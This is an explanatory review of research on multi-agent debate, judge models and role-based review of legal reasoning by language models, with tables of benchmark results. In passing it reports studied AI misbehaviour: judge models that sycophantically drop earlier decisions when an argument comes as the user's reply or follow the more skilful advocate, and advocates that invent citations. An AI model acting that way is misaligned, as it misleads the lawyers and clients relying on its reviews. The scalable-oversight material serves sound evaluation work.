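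The objection was accurate but incomplete, because Article 359 lets the parties agree on different terms. The printed example quotes only Article 357. If the agents had only that article, the missing article was as much a problem as the extra round of debate. A reviewer of a real contract or memorandum could likewise object to a correct statement after checking it against only the provision that the draft cites.

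### More agents and more rounds

Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of agents from two to five and the number of rounds from one to five, using Qwen3-8B and ranked voting. Accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell with more rounds. They call the decline "over-deliberation drift" and attribute it to the agents' instructions to criticise earlier answers, which lead them to raise needless doubts once they run out of real faults in a long debate. They recommend stopping as soon as all the agents agree, which would have preserved the correct answer on Article 357 but not the one on Article 136(2). They show the two trends only as fitted lines, do not test whether either could be due to chance, and do not say which personas the fourth and fifth agents played.

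Kaesberg and colleagues found the same two trends on general reasoning questions, with up to ten agents and up to ten rounds, although accuracy jumped again at the tenth round. They also ran a test closer to review, in which agents received the group's final answer and could challenge it. Agents who had also seen the preceding discussion challenged the answer less often. Overall, the challenges did not improve the answers, and on the reasoning tasks they made about 3% of the answers worse.

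Changing the first round helped more. Because the agents usually spoke in turn, the later ones tended to refine the first answer instead of proposing their own. When every agent had to write an answer before reading the others', accuracy rose by 3.3% on average. L-MAD's agents seem to have spoken in turn from the start, since Agents 2 and 3 open their first messages by agreeing with Agent 1. Some of the copying may therefore come from the speaking order, which would be easy to change.

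### Split votes as a signal for human review

One advantage of voting over forced consensus is that it leaves a record of disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues report that, for mid-tier models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes 48% of the time. About a quarter of the votes were split. The researchers suggest sending the split votes to a human expert and "confidently automating" the unanimous ones.

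The paper's figures do not support that confidence. Of 100 questions, 75 would produce a unanimous vote, with 22.5 wrong answers, and 25 would produce a split vote, with 13 wrong answers. A lawyer who checked only the split votes and corrected every error in them would raise accuracy from 64.5% to 77.5%. The other 22.5 errors, 63% of the total, would remain in unanimous answers that no human reviews. Checking 25 questions at random would correct about nine errors, so checking the split votes instead would correct only about four more per 100 questions.

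If the lawyer reviewed every answer with a split vote, the review would cover 37% of the wrong answers (the detection rate). It would also cover 12 of the 64.5 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 19%.

The signal may work better with stronger models. An overall accuracy of 64.5% is close to what Llama3.1-8B achieved with voting and far below the three Qwen models, which scored about 85% or more. Nguyen and colleagues do not say which models count as mid-tier, and they do not report the Qwen models' unanimous and split votes separately. Those models must have been right more often when unanimous, but the published results are not enough to calculate how many errors a human would still miss.

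The winning team at COLIEE 2026 used disagreement differently, to trigger further review by models. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes a vote among nine combinations of model and prompt from three model families. In one version, three models re-examined a question whenever the margin was a single vote, and their conclusions supplied two of the nine final votes. This version answered 79 of the 82 questions from 2025 correctly, against 77 for a plain nine-way vote. On one of the remaining questions, all nine combinations gave the same wrong answer, failing to distinguish "all" from "any", so a system that reviews only close votes would not have re-examined it.

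### The questions that debate did not solve

According to Nguyen and colleagues, L-MAD consistently performed poorly on about 17–24% of the questions. They describe most of these as "universally failed" cases that require legal knowledge missing from the supplied text. All the agents share one base model, so if it lacks that knowledge, discussion among them cannot supply it.

The 17% figure is too high to be the share of questions that every setup got wrong. On the three test sets, the most accurate setup missed 4 of 82 questions, 5 of 73 and 14 of 109, or about 5%, 7% and 13%. The share that every setup missed cannot be higher than that. Of the four models, only Llama3.1-8B missed as many as 17% under its own best setup.

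The explanation is more plausible than the number. The question on Article 136(2) is hard to answer without knowing how lawyers read the proviso, but missing knowledge is not the only cause of errors. Alshehri and colleagues' method missed only three of the 82 questions, and they traced those errors to exceptions and to words such as "all" and "any", which a careful reader can find in the text. A better base model could probably have answered many of the questions that L-MAD got wrong with a weak one.

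### Whether the debate or the personas caused the gain

Two of the four models improved by more than a trivial amount. The comparison with repeated sampling is too weak to show that debate was the reason, because the model drew its three samples at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0.1 it almost always picks the most likely one, so the samples would have been nearly identical. On two of the three test sets, Llama3.1-8B got the same score in all three runs of the plain question. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vote averaged 80.73%, the same as the IRAC prompt without a vote.

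The vote also took fewer calls to the model. It needed three, while three agents who debate for three rounds and then vote need about twelve, with more text to read each time. Consensus takes fewer calls than that debate. In the experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, it took 1.42 rounds on average, or four to five messages among three agents.

More randomness alone might not have closed the gap. Alshehri and colleagues took three samples from a much larger Qwen model at a temperature of 0.7, and accuracy on 258 older COLIEE questions rose only from 84.1% to 84.9%. Varying the instructions seems to have helped more. Llama-3.3-70B scored 80.2% and 80.6% on those questions with two prompts, and 87.2% when it voted over three. That gain is about as large as L-MAD's best, without debate or personas. It is somewhat inflated, because the team chose the best combination using the same questions.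 It is still the comparison most needed for judging L-MAD, since three personas are also three different prompts.

The baseline prompts, even the IRAC prompt, had another handicap because they told the model to output its decision first and a brief reason second. Unless the model reasons in a separate step beforehand, it answers yes or no before it has worked through the article. In the printed debates, the agents give their reasons first, which could explain why Agent 1 found the exception in Article 102 when the single model did not.

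Changing the prompt can greatly affect accuracy on this task. Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, gave one DeepSeek model the same 82 questions with two different prompts. The model answered 72 correctly when the prompt included worked examples, but only 41, no better than guessing, when the prompt set out a strict step-by-step procedure.

L-MAD did not test a debate without personas, so the experiment cannot show whether the roles helped. Even the baselines used a role, because their prompts also describe the model as an expert in Japanese civil law. A persona-free debate would have been easy to run. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for debate experiments that Nguyen and colleagues cite, has a setting for this purpose that replaces each persona with a plain label such as "Participant 1".

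The nearest substitute is *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 250 questions from each of five test sets, including COLIEE in English. In one design, three committee members without professions debated each question, using nine calls to the model. In a second, a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge used four calls. A single model working alone used one. Average F1 scores across the five sets differed by no more than 1.5 points. Because the designs differ in more than their roles, this comparison does not isolate the effect of a persona, but it gives no sign of a large one.

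The debate and the single model had similar scores but disagreed on up to about a tenth of the questions. The debate was right in 51.9% of those cases, so it corrected about as many errors as it introduced.

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compares ways to end a debate. Debate did slightly worse than a single model. On 100 yes-or-no questions about contracts, GPT-5-mini alone was right 83.4% of the time. Three instances of it scored 80.6% when the debate ended as soon as a majority agreed, and requiring unanimity did no better.

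## What a judge adds after the advocates have argued

L-MAD's debates ended in agreement or a vote, without a separate judge to weigh the arguments. *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) tested the effect of adding one. Advocate models argued for two rounds over contract questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, with and without a judge model to decide afterwards. Accuracy was higher with the judge in all three set-ups that used the same model throughout.

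The abstract reports the direction of this effect but not its size, and it does not name the models. If a judge made no difference and each result was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all three would still be gains one time in eight. The benefit also depends on the baseline. Two advocates arguing opposite sides do not produce a single answer, so without a judge some other rule has to pick one, and a judge will look useful if that rule is poor. The abstract mentions no comparison with a single model answering alone. The experiment tests a judge's choice between arguments, not its review of a finished draft.

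### A judge who may not have seen the contract

Bilgin and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, describe a similar test in more detail. It used 100 yes-or-no contract questions. Three, five or seven agents read passages from a contract and answered a question about it, such as whether it restricts a party from assigning the contract to someone else. If all the agents agreed after the first round, their answer stood. Otherwise GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, scored each argument from 0 to 5 on eight qualities, including logical structure, quality of evidence, clarity and the handling of counterarguments. The agents then argued a second round, and the judge scored them again. If the same answer had the higher average score in both rounds, it won. If the lead changed, the agents' majority decided.

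With three agents, the judge raised accuracy from 67.2% under a majority vote to 69.8% for Llama 3.1, and from 64.4% to 64.8% for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. With the judge, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 70.8% for Qwen2.5 and from 80.6% to 80.2% for GPT-5-mini. None of these changes is large compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of up to 3.3 points. The GPT-5-mini result is the most relevant to review by one model in several roles, because the judge and the agents were the same model in that test. The judge helped more on general-knowledge questions, where accuracy for three Phi-4 agents rose from 60.4% to 67.2%.

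When GPT-5-mini judged three Llama agents, the system scored 69.8%, well below the 83.4% that GPT-5-mini scored alone. Some of that gap must come from wrong answers on which all the agents agreed, since those were not sent to the judge. Another likely cause is that the judge's published prompt contains the agents' arguments but neither the question nor the contract passages, so the judge can score an argument's "factual grounding" only by how well grounded it sounds. On these questions, giving GPT-5-mini the contract and asking it for the answer worked better than using it as a judge.

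### Debate-Feedback

*Debate-Feedback* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to predict court decisions, in which the judge reads the case itself. The judge model first makes a prediction from a description of the case, the plaintiff's claim and the defendant's statement. Two debaters then argue from opposing positions and comment on each other's arguments. A separate assistant model estimates how reliable each comment is, and the judge predicts again after reading the case, a summary of the debate and the reliability estimates.

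Two safeguards limit the damage from a bad debate. If the comments fall below a reliability threshold, the judge ignores them and predicts from the case alone. If they pass, the system averages the new prediction with the previous one:

new result = (1 − *T*) × previous result + *T* × latest prediction.

Chen and colleagues set *T* to 0.5. Suppose the judge first gives the plaintiff a 70% chance of winning and lowers this to 40% after the debate. The recorded result is 55%, so the system still predicts a win for the plaintiff. To reverse that prediction, the judge's estimate after the debate would have to be below 30%.

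The tests used two collections of past cases. For CaseLaw, the system predicted whether the plaintiff or the defendant won. For CAIL18, a Chinese collection, it predicted which articles of law applied to the facts.

| System, all using GPT-4o | CaseLaw accuracy | CAIL18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 64% | 31% |
| Debate and judge | 66% | 42% |
| Debate, judge and assistant model | 67% | 45% |

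The gain is small on CaseLaw and large on CAIL18, but the system was still wrong more often than right on CAIL18. Its best macro-F1 score there was 0.16 out of 1, on a measure that gives each article equal weight, however rare.

Chen and colleagues also compared the system with other ways of prompting on 12,000 CaseLaw cases and 3,000 from CAIL18. The best alternative was Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own attempt and tries again. It scored 64.5% on CaseLaw and 31.8% on CAIL18, against 66.2% and 41.9% for debate with a judge. Chen and colleagues write that they used the smaller GPT-4o-mini for this comparison, yet all four accuracies they give for debate round to the GPT-4o figures in the table. If they reused the GPT-4o results, debate had the advantage of a stronger model.

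The only ablation removed the assistant model, which lowered scores by one point on CaseLaw and three on CAIL18. Chen and colleagues trained the assistant on earlier debates, with labels derived from each case's actual outcome, so unlike the roles played by the base model, it brought in outside information about which arguments tend to match the result. They did not test the debate without the averaging step, and they acknowledge that they did not closely investigate what each component contributed. They also observed that a simple debate sometimes made predictions worse, which they attribute to the difficulty of getting the plaintiff's and defendant's advocates to agree.

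### Following the better advocate

A judge who ignores the arguments adds nothing to a single answer, and one who always follows the more skilful argument does harm when that side is wrong. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how far judge models tend to follow the more skilful argument. This evidence again concerns a judge's choice between arguments.

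The experiment used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four advocate models of different strength wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. A judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always from two different advocates, and had to name the winner. Each advocate had the same chance of representing either party. Twenty judge set-ups made about 24,000 decisions in total.

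For two advocates who meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the cases, the persuadability of the judge is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

The score is the more successful advocate's win rate minus 0.5, so an even split scores 0 and a judge who sides with one advocate three times out of four scores 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the more successful advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. For the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the range was 63% to 91%. The averages slightly overstate the effect because the formula counts departures from an even split in either direction, and with roughly 100 meetings per pair, luck alone would produce a score of about 0.04.

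The table shows seven of the judge set-ups, with all figures in per cent. The last three columns come from follow-up tests, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

| Judge model | Better advocate wins, average | Better advocate wins, most unequal pair | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after an opposing argument only | Same, with the judge's earlier decision shown |
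|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long reasoning | 60 | 73 | 18 | 11 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, long reasoning | 61 | 67 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61 | 72 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69 | 90 | 16 | 76 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 70 | 82 | 26 | 93 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning on | 70 | 85 | 27 | 82 | 63 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 77 |

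Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed its verdicts most on average, and DeepSeek-chat changed its verdicts most for the unequal pair. GPT-5-nano seems the hardest to persuade, but reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed its verdict 58% of the time (third column of figures), compared with 50% for a coin toss. Suttle and Lillis conclude that some small models resist the better advocate only because they cannot tell which argument is better. Even the steadiest judge changed its verdict in 11% of cases when the order was reversed, although the order has no legal relevance. A designer can detect this with one extra run, by giving the judge the comments in a different order, and can send any case with two different verdicts to a person.

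Being persuaded is not always a mistake. Competent judges had disagreed in these appeals, so there was no agreed right answer, and a stronger advocate may have won by raising a better point. Suttle and Lillis tested this by setting an advocate against itself and giving only one side the real lawyers' arguments. The better-informed side won more often in all eight match-ups, so legal content had some effect, though in seven of them the difference was not significant on its own.

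A less defensible influence was the number of separate arguments each side made. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. A reviewing role that lists many objections could therefore win or lose because of the list's length, depending on which model judges it. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments for the same side both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the judge models did. Neither rated GPT-4o the worst, though the judge models consistently found it least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are a weak standard.

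Nobody has put the same arguments to human judges. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that we therefore don't know whether the models are easier or harder to persuade than the judges they might assist.

### When nobody defends the draft

In role-based review, the lawyer, the investigator and the member of the public all look for faults, and usually no role defends the draft. The last two columns of the table come closer to that situation. Suttle and Lillis first had each judge decide a case from the facts alone, then showed it a GPT-5.1 argument for the other party, with no argument in reply. Qwen3-32B changed its conclusion in 93% of trials and DeepSeek-chat in 76%. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did so in 7% to 19%.

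The way the prompt presented the earlier decision made a large difference for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the judge's decision in 55% of trials, instead of 11%, when that decision appeared as its own previous turn in a conversation and the opposing argument came as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 became slightly less likely to change the decision when it was presented this way. A judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 should therefore receive the draft and the comments together in a fresh prompt, because it might accept most of the false alarms if it continued the drafter's conversation.

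Experiments outside law have looked at how a judge handles a critic's objections to an answer. One model answers a coding or logic problem, a second copy of that model comments on the answer, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates the value of the objection from that of the later argument by including one condition where the judge sees only the answer and another where it also sees the critic's opening comment.

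The results are mixed. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate improved judgements in five of eight pairings of debater and judge. Judgements improved on wrong answers and did not get worse on right ones, which is what a reviewer should achieve. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so it did not have to invent a fault in a correct answer. Elasky and Nakasako tested debate on programming tasks and abstract puzzles and found that it did not meaningfully improve verdicts over letting a single model argue for its own answer.

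Argument after the first objection seems to add little. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic's opening comment alone helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also found no benefit from more turns. For role-based review, these results favour having each role comment once, separately, as in the Multi-role Checker, rather than having the roles discuss the analysis.

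### A reviewer split into four roles

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) proposes a design that gives the judge something to check the objections against. In Wahi's account, a single reviewer gathers facts, weighs them favourably, weighs them critically and gives a verdict, all in one pass. The models Wahi had used tended to be lenient, and a model that has already formed a view may collect the facts that support that view. The proposal assigns each of these four jobs to a separate role.

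The examiner reads the work and records what it contains, without scoring it or commenting on its quality. The advocate argues for the highest score that this record supports and cites entries from it. The challenger argues the opposite case. The last role, which Wahi calls the adjudicator, must check the challenger's findings against the record before accepting them, set aside speculative ones that the advocate has answered, and write its reasons before its scores.

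In Wahi's scheme for grading software on a five-point scale, some of the adjudicator's findings automatically limit the score. For example, a program has a "resource leak" if it takes up memory or opens a file and never releases it. If the adjudicator confirms a critical leak, the robustness score cannot exceed 2, however good the advocate's argument, and the adjudicator cannot waive that limit.

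For the invented contract, the examiner would list both halves of clause 9 and the sentence in clause 14 about email. The challenger would object that 19 November falls in the barred period, and the adjudicator would confirm this from the examiner's entry for clause 9. The adjudicator would reject an objection that an email is not written notice, based on the entry for clause 14. A fixed rule might then block any draft with a confirmed missed exception from going to the client.

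The weak point is the record, because if the examiner copies only the first half of clause 9, the other three roles will argue from an incomplete text and may all accept the wrong date. The adjudicator would need the contract itself as well as the examiner's list. Fixed consequences also make a false alarm more harmful once the adjudicator has wrongly confirmed it. They suit faults that are either present or absent, as a missed exception usually is, rather than judgments such as whether a term is unreasonable.

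Wahi has not run the four roles together from start to finish, even on code, and makes no claim about their performance. The design would take four model calls instead of one. Wahi also warns that adversarial debate can make a verdict more confident without making it more accurate. The user would then get a well-argued transcript and a score as lenient as before.

### What a judge needs in order to help

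Access to the source text matters most. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) studied judges who could not read the text in dispute and had to rely on debaters who could. It expresses the value of debate as

(accuracy with debate − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy with no help).

If a judge gets 50% right with no help, 70% after a debate and 90% with the text, debate has closed half the gap between having no help and having the text. In the experiments, debate closed more of this gap than a single adviser did, and stronger judges gained more from it. But the benchmark is a judge who has read the text, so a firm that has the contract and can fit it in the prompt has no reason to withhold it from the judge.

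Judges do not always check what they could. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes judges that failed to improve because they summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* compares a simulated trial with the real one. The human judge had a statement returned to the defendant for verification before accepting it as evidence, but the simulated judge did not make this kind of check. The judge prompt in Shen and colleagues' system does not require it either, though a prompt can do so by telling the judge to rule on each objection separately and quote the words of the source that support or defeat it.

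Software can do part of that work. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used a tool that compared the debaters' quotations with the original passage. Such a tool would catch an invented clause, but it would pass an accurate quotation of only the first half of clause 9, so the judge still has to read the rest of the sentence.

The judge must also be able to reject every objection and leave the draft unchanged. Debate-Feedback allows something similar when it discards an unreliable debate and returns to the case. A judge told to "combine" or "incorporate" the comments loses that option, and one given three critical comments with no defence will find it harder to use. A tester could easily measure this ability by pairing drafts that lawyers have approved with plausible but false objections and counting how often the judge spoils a correct passage. None of these legal experiments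 included such a test.

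## Roles that must check claims against case facts or statutes

A reviewing role that is given the case file or the statute can check a claim against it instead of judging how plausible the claim sounds. This makes the role's objections more useful. But if an experiment adds the roles and the source material together, its results are harder to interpret, because either could have produced the improvement.

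Suppose a lawyer role with clause 9 of the toy contract in its prompt notices the winter exception. To find out whether the role mattered, a tester would have to give the same clause to a reviewer with no assigned profession, then run both reviewers without the clause. None of the experiments below ran all four versions, although some changed either the role or the supplied text while keeping the other fixed.

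### Arguments built from lists of facts

In *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, Zhang and Ashley (2025) tested a system close to role-based review. One role checks a finished piece of legal argument against a list of facts, another comments on its strength, and the writer revises it. The arguments concern American trade secret cases, in which a plaintiff claims that a defendant misused confidential information.

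The system represents each case as a list of factors, a method researchers developed long before language models. A factor is a standard type of fact that tends to favour one side, and there are 26 in total. For example, "security measures" favours the plaintiff and "disclosure in negotiations" favours the defendant. For decided cases, the representation also includes the winner.

In an example from the prompts, the current case has three factors: the parties agreed not to disclose the information, the plaintiff took security measures, and the plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations. The plaintiff cites a precedent that a plaintiff won and that shares the first two factors. The defendant replies that the precedent also had the factor "brought tools", which the current case lacks. The defendant then cites a second precedent, which a defendant won and which also involved disclosure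 in negotiations. The plaintiff answers that the agreement in that case was not specific, and that the case lacked the two factors that help the plaintiff here.

A checker with the lists can detect misstated facts in such an argument, such as a factor that the current case does not have. It can also detect misdescribed precedents, including those where the argument names the wrong winner. The lists contain no rules of law, so the system does not test whether a reviewer would find a misread rule.

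### The analyst, the polisher and the option to stop

A model writes each of the three steps separately. The Factor Analyst compares the step with the lists and then marks it valid, returns it for correction or makes the system abstain, meaning that it produces no argument. The analyst must require abstention if the current case and the cited precedent share no factors, or if the precedent went against the party citing it. The Argument Polisher uses the analyst's report to look for weak reasoning and useful factors that the writer left out. The writer revises the step at most once, and both roles then check it again. A complete argument normally takes 9 to 18 calls to the model, compared with one for the simplest baseline.

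Zhang and Ashley generated 90 sets of three cases for each of three scenarios, with four to six factors per case. In the "arguable" sets, each side has a suitable precedent. In the "mismatched" sets, each side's precedent was decided for the other side. In the "non-arguable" sets, the current case shares no factor with either precedent. The correct response to the mismatched and non-arguable sets is to abstain.

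The baselines were a single model, a single model with extra instructions to avoid invented factors and abstain when necessary, and two advocates who argued in turn without reviewers. GPT-4.1 extracted the factors from every argument for scoring. Hallucination accuracy is

1 − (factors wrongly attributed to a case / all factors in the three cases),

and factor recall is the share of the listed factors that the argument mentions. Each cell below gives the best baseline's percentage, followed by the percentage with the two reviewing roles.

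| Model | Hallucination accuracy, non-arguable | Factor recall, arguable | Correct abstention, mismatched | Correct abstention, non-arguable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.63 → 94.63 | 89.55 → 90.30 | 8.89 → 73.33 | 0.00 → 13.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.88 → 91.72 | 82.15 → 88.58 | 1.11 → 92.22 | 17.78 → 26.67 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 97.67 → 96.47 | 93.90 → 94.18 | 8.89 → 87.78 | 11.11 → 87.78 |
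| Llama-4-Scout | 91.83 → 98.14 | 95.76 → 96.51 | 2.22 → 92.22 | 0.00 → 42.22 |

Every method received the same factor lists, so the lists alone cannot explain these differences. The reviewed version also made many more model calls, had a precise stopping rule, and included a role told to check the argument against the lists.

The reviewers added less than one percentage point of factor recall for three of the four models. Writing the steps in separate calls helped more. For example, Llama-4-Scout's recall rose from 90.02% with a single model to 95.76% with two advocates, and adding the reviewers raised it only to 96.51%. GPT-4o-mini gained substantially from both changes. Recall is a generous measure here because it counts every factor an argument mentions, relevant or not, and the polisher's prompt includes an instruction for the writer to use more of them.

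On arguable sets, which are closest to ordinary legal work, every method had a hallucination accuracy above 98%, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the reviewers than without them. The reviewers helped mainly on non-arguable sets. Part of that improvement came from abstaining, since an argument that the system never writes contains no invented factors. But GPT-4o abstained on only 13.33% of those sets, and that alone would have raised the single-model score from 87.63% to about 89.3%. With the reviewers, GPT-4o scored 94.63%, so the analyst's corrections probably removed real errors.

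The writing prompt may have caused some of those errors. Its sample argument includes the claim that the current case "also has F12", but F12 is not in the sample case's list of factors. A model that followed this example would invent factors, so a better writing prompt might have made some of the review unnecessary.

### How much the permission to abstain explains

Abstention improved the most, but this gain is the hardest to attribute to the roles. The analyst's prompt states when to stop. The writing prompt, as printed, only tells the model to "state that clearly" if it has no valid argument, yet the scoring counts only the output "TERMINATE". A baseline model that explained in its own words that no precedent fitted would apparently have scored zero.

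In a companion experiment without reviewing roles, reported in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues clearly instructed single models to output a set phrase and stop if the cases shared no factor. GPT-4o did so on 26 of 30 non-arguable sets (86.67%), far more often than with the two reviewing roles. Llama-4-Maverick did so on 50%, less often than with the reviewers, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Scout never did. The percentages from the two experiments are not directly comparable because the prompts and case sets differed, with about twelve factors per case in one and five in the other. Still, the results suggest that a clear instruction to stop can work better than an additional role for some models.

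A few lines of software could apply this rule correctly every time by comparing the two lists and checking who won the precedent. GPT-4o, playing the analyst with both lists and an exact rule in its prompt, still failed to stop 78 of the 90 non-arguable sets, so a reviewer can have the right source and still not check it properly.

Zhang and Ashley do not report how often the system wrongly refused to argue an arguable case. If the scorers counted a refusal as mentioning no factors, GPT-4o's recall of 90.30% implies that it wrongly refused at most about one arguable case in ten. They also did not remove the analyst, the polisher or the stopping rule one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

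A factor list also leaves out much of what lawyers argue about. Somebody has to decide which factors a real case file contains, and the importance of a difference between two cases depends on the other facts. Suppose the owner of a secret in a precedent took security measures, while the owner in the current case did not but made the other side sign a confidentiality agreement. A lawyer could reply that the difference matters less because both owners took care to protect their secrets.

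Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, gave models two factor lists and a chart linking each factor to broader legal concerns. The models listed the differences between cases accurately, but when they had to name every difference that could not be explained away using the chart, only 11% to 34% of their answers were completely correct. The Factor Analyst would pass an argument that relied on a real but trivial difference, because it is prompted only to check whether the difference exists.

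### LabourCrew

*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) checks claims against the text of a statute instead of a list of facts. It answers questions in Bangla about the Bangladesh Labour Act of 2006. Its advocates debate an answer, and later components review the advocates' claims before releasing them. GPT-4o-mini plays the roles that need a language model. Of the eleven components, the Citation Checker and the Supervisor, which handles failures, are ordinary software.

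Statutes often state a rule in one place and its exception in another, so a search system that cuts the text into equal lengths may return only the rule. LabourCrew divides the Act by section and records links between rules, exceptions and cross-references. After a search finds matching sections, a component called the Link Hopper follows these links for up to three steps. In one published run, the system correctly answered that section 15 exempts small establishments from sections 12 to 18.

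The Worker Counsel then argues for the duties the Act imposes on employers, while the Employer Counsel looks for exceptions and preconditions that defeat those duties. A Legal Interpreter states the governing rule without declaring a winner. Each advocate must support every claim with the identifier of a retrieved passage and a short exact quotation, and makes no claim if the passages do not support one.

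The advocates have no search tool. Faria and colleagues write that this makes citing unretrieved text "impossible", but a language model can still write an invented identifier or quotation. Software has to catch those, by looking up each identifier among the retrieved passages and searching the passage for the quoted words. The results feed into a score for each claim:

trust = 0.35 × validity + 0.25 × fidelity + 0.20 × provenance + 0.20 × confidence.

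Validity is the share of cited identifiers that exist among the retrieved passages, and fidelity is the share of quotations that match word for word. Provenance depends on how the system retrieved the passages, and confidence is the advocate's own estimate. The system accepts a claim if its score reaches a threshold. Faria and colleagues set the threshold from claims labelled by a legal reviewer, using a statistical method designed to keep the average rate of wrongly accepted claims below 10%. The measured rate was 8.1%, compared with 14.7% when a language model decided which claims to accept. The labelled claims came from the same set of 500 questions as the tests, and it is unclear whether the 8.1% was measured on data that had not been used to set the threshold.

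The formula does not measure whether a quotation supports the claim, so a claim based on half of a sentence could get the highest score. A language model called the Trust Auditor looks for missing exceptions and can request another search, but its opinion does not decide whether a claim passes when the system uses the threshold.

### What LabourCrew's tests separate

One test kept all the roles and changed only their access to evidence. When the advocates could search for themselves, 6.4% of claims were unsupported, compared with 1.2% when they could use only the retrieved passages. Since the roles stayed the same, the drop came from the restriction. It may partly reflect the definition of "unsupported". Faria and colleagues explain that advocates who could search often cited text that the system had not recorded and so could not verify. Some of that text may have been genuine and relevant.

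Another test removed one component at a time. Citation precision in the table is the share of accepted claims' citations that pass the system's own checks. Context recall is the share of the reference answer that the retrieved passages support, and answer relevancy is GPT-4.1's rating of how directly the answer addresses the question. All three run from 0 to 1.

| Version | Citation precision | Context recall | Answer relevancy |
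|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.991 | 0.913 | 0.862 |
| Without Trust Auditor | 0.842 | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| Without Citation Checker | 0.912 | 0.899 | 0.836 |
| Without Link Hopper | 0.923 | 0.844 | 0.842 |
| Without Worker Counsel | 0.964 | 0.905 | 0.833 |
| Without Employer Counsel | 0.978 | 0.908 | 0.846 |
| Without Legal Interpreter | 0.982 | 0.904 | 0.838 |

Removing a checking or retrieval component lowered citation precision by 7 to 15 points, while removing a role that argues or interprets lowered it by 1 to 3. With both checks removed but the arguing roles kept, 44.1% of citations failed, so debate did not keep citations accurate even though the roles were given the statute. However, the comparison is biased in favour of the checks, because the Citation Checker deletes claims that fail much the same test used for scoring.

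The arguing roles look more useful when judged by answer relevancy, where removing the Worker Counsel caused the largest drop. An answer that covers the worker's side may well address more of a worker's question. But a wrong answer can also be relevant, and none of the three scores measures whether an answer states the law correctly. Two evaluators, one an expert in labour law, gave a sample of the full system's answers an average of 4.61 out of 5 for correctness, but they did not rate any version with a role removed.

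Small differences in the table deserve caution. The Citation Checker runs after the last search, so it should not affect which passages the system retrieves, yet context recall fell from 0.913 to 0.899 when it was removed. Faria and colleagues do not explain why.

They also never removed both advocates at once, which would have tested the debate itself. They describe a baseline that uses the same model without roles, retrieves passages once and answers directly, but they report no results for it. The three retrieval systems they report scored between 0.815 and 0.839 on answer relevancy. Those systems also search differently from the debate system, so its lead of at least 0.023 could come from better retrieval.

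Legal-knowledge tools likewise improved the accuracy of the facts stated by Shen and colleagues' agent more than the panel of roles did. *LawThinker* (2026) describes a legal research agent that performed worse in all six test scenarios without the component that verifies its intermediate reasoning.

LabourCrew's recovery from failures is a separate gain in software reliability. In a plain sequence of agents, one failed call could end the run, and 71 of 500 runs failed. A supervisor that isolated the failed agent reduced this to 24, retrying reduced it to 6, and the complete design reduced it to 5. If one advocate still fails, the system can answer from the other's claims and mark the missing side. This is useful in any system with many roles, but more roles also mean more calls that can fail.

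### Testing the text and the roles separately

In *GRACE*, a set of 1,915 questions and answers on Canadian federal legislation, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the source text without any debate or reviewing roles. Nearly half of the questions ask a model, working alone, to argue for an assigned party. In one example, an Act bans non-Canadians from buying residential property, but a later subsection exempts purchases by foreign states for diplomatic purposes. A model arguing for an embassy has to find that subsection.

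The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, and a version they had trained on GRACE. Both answered 195 questions, once with the relevant Act in the prompt and once without it.

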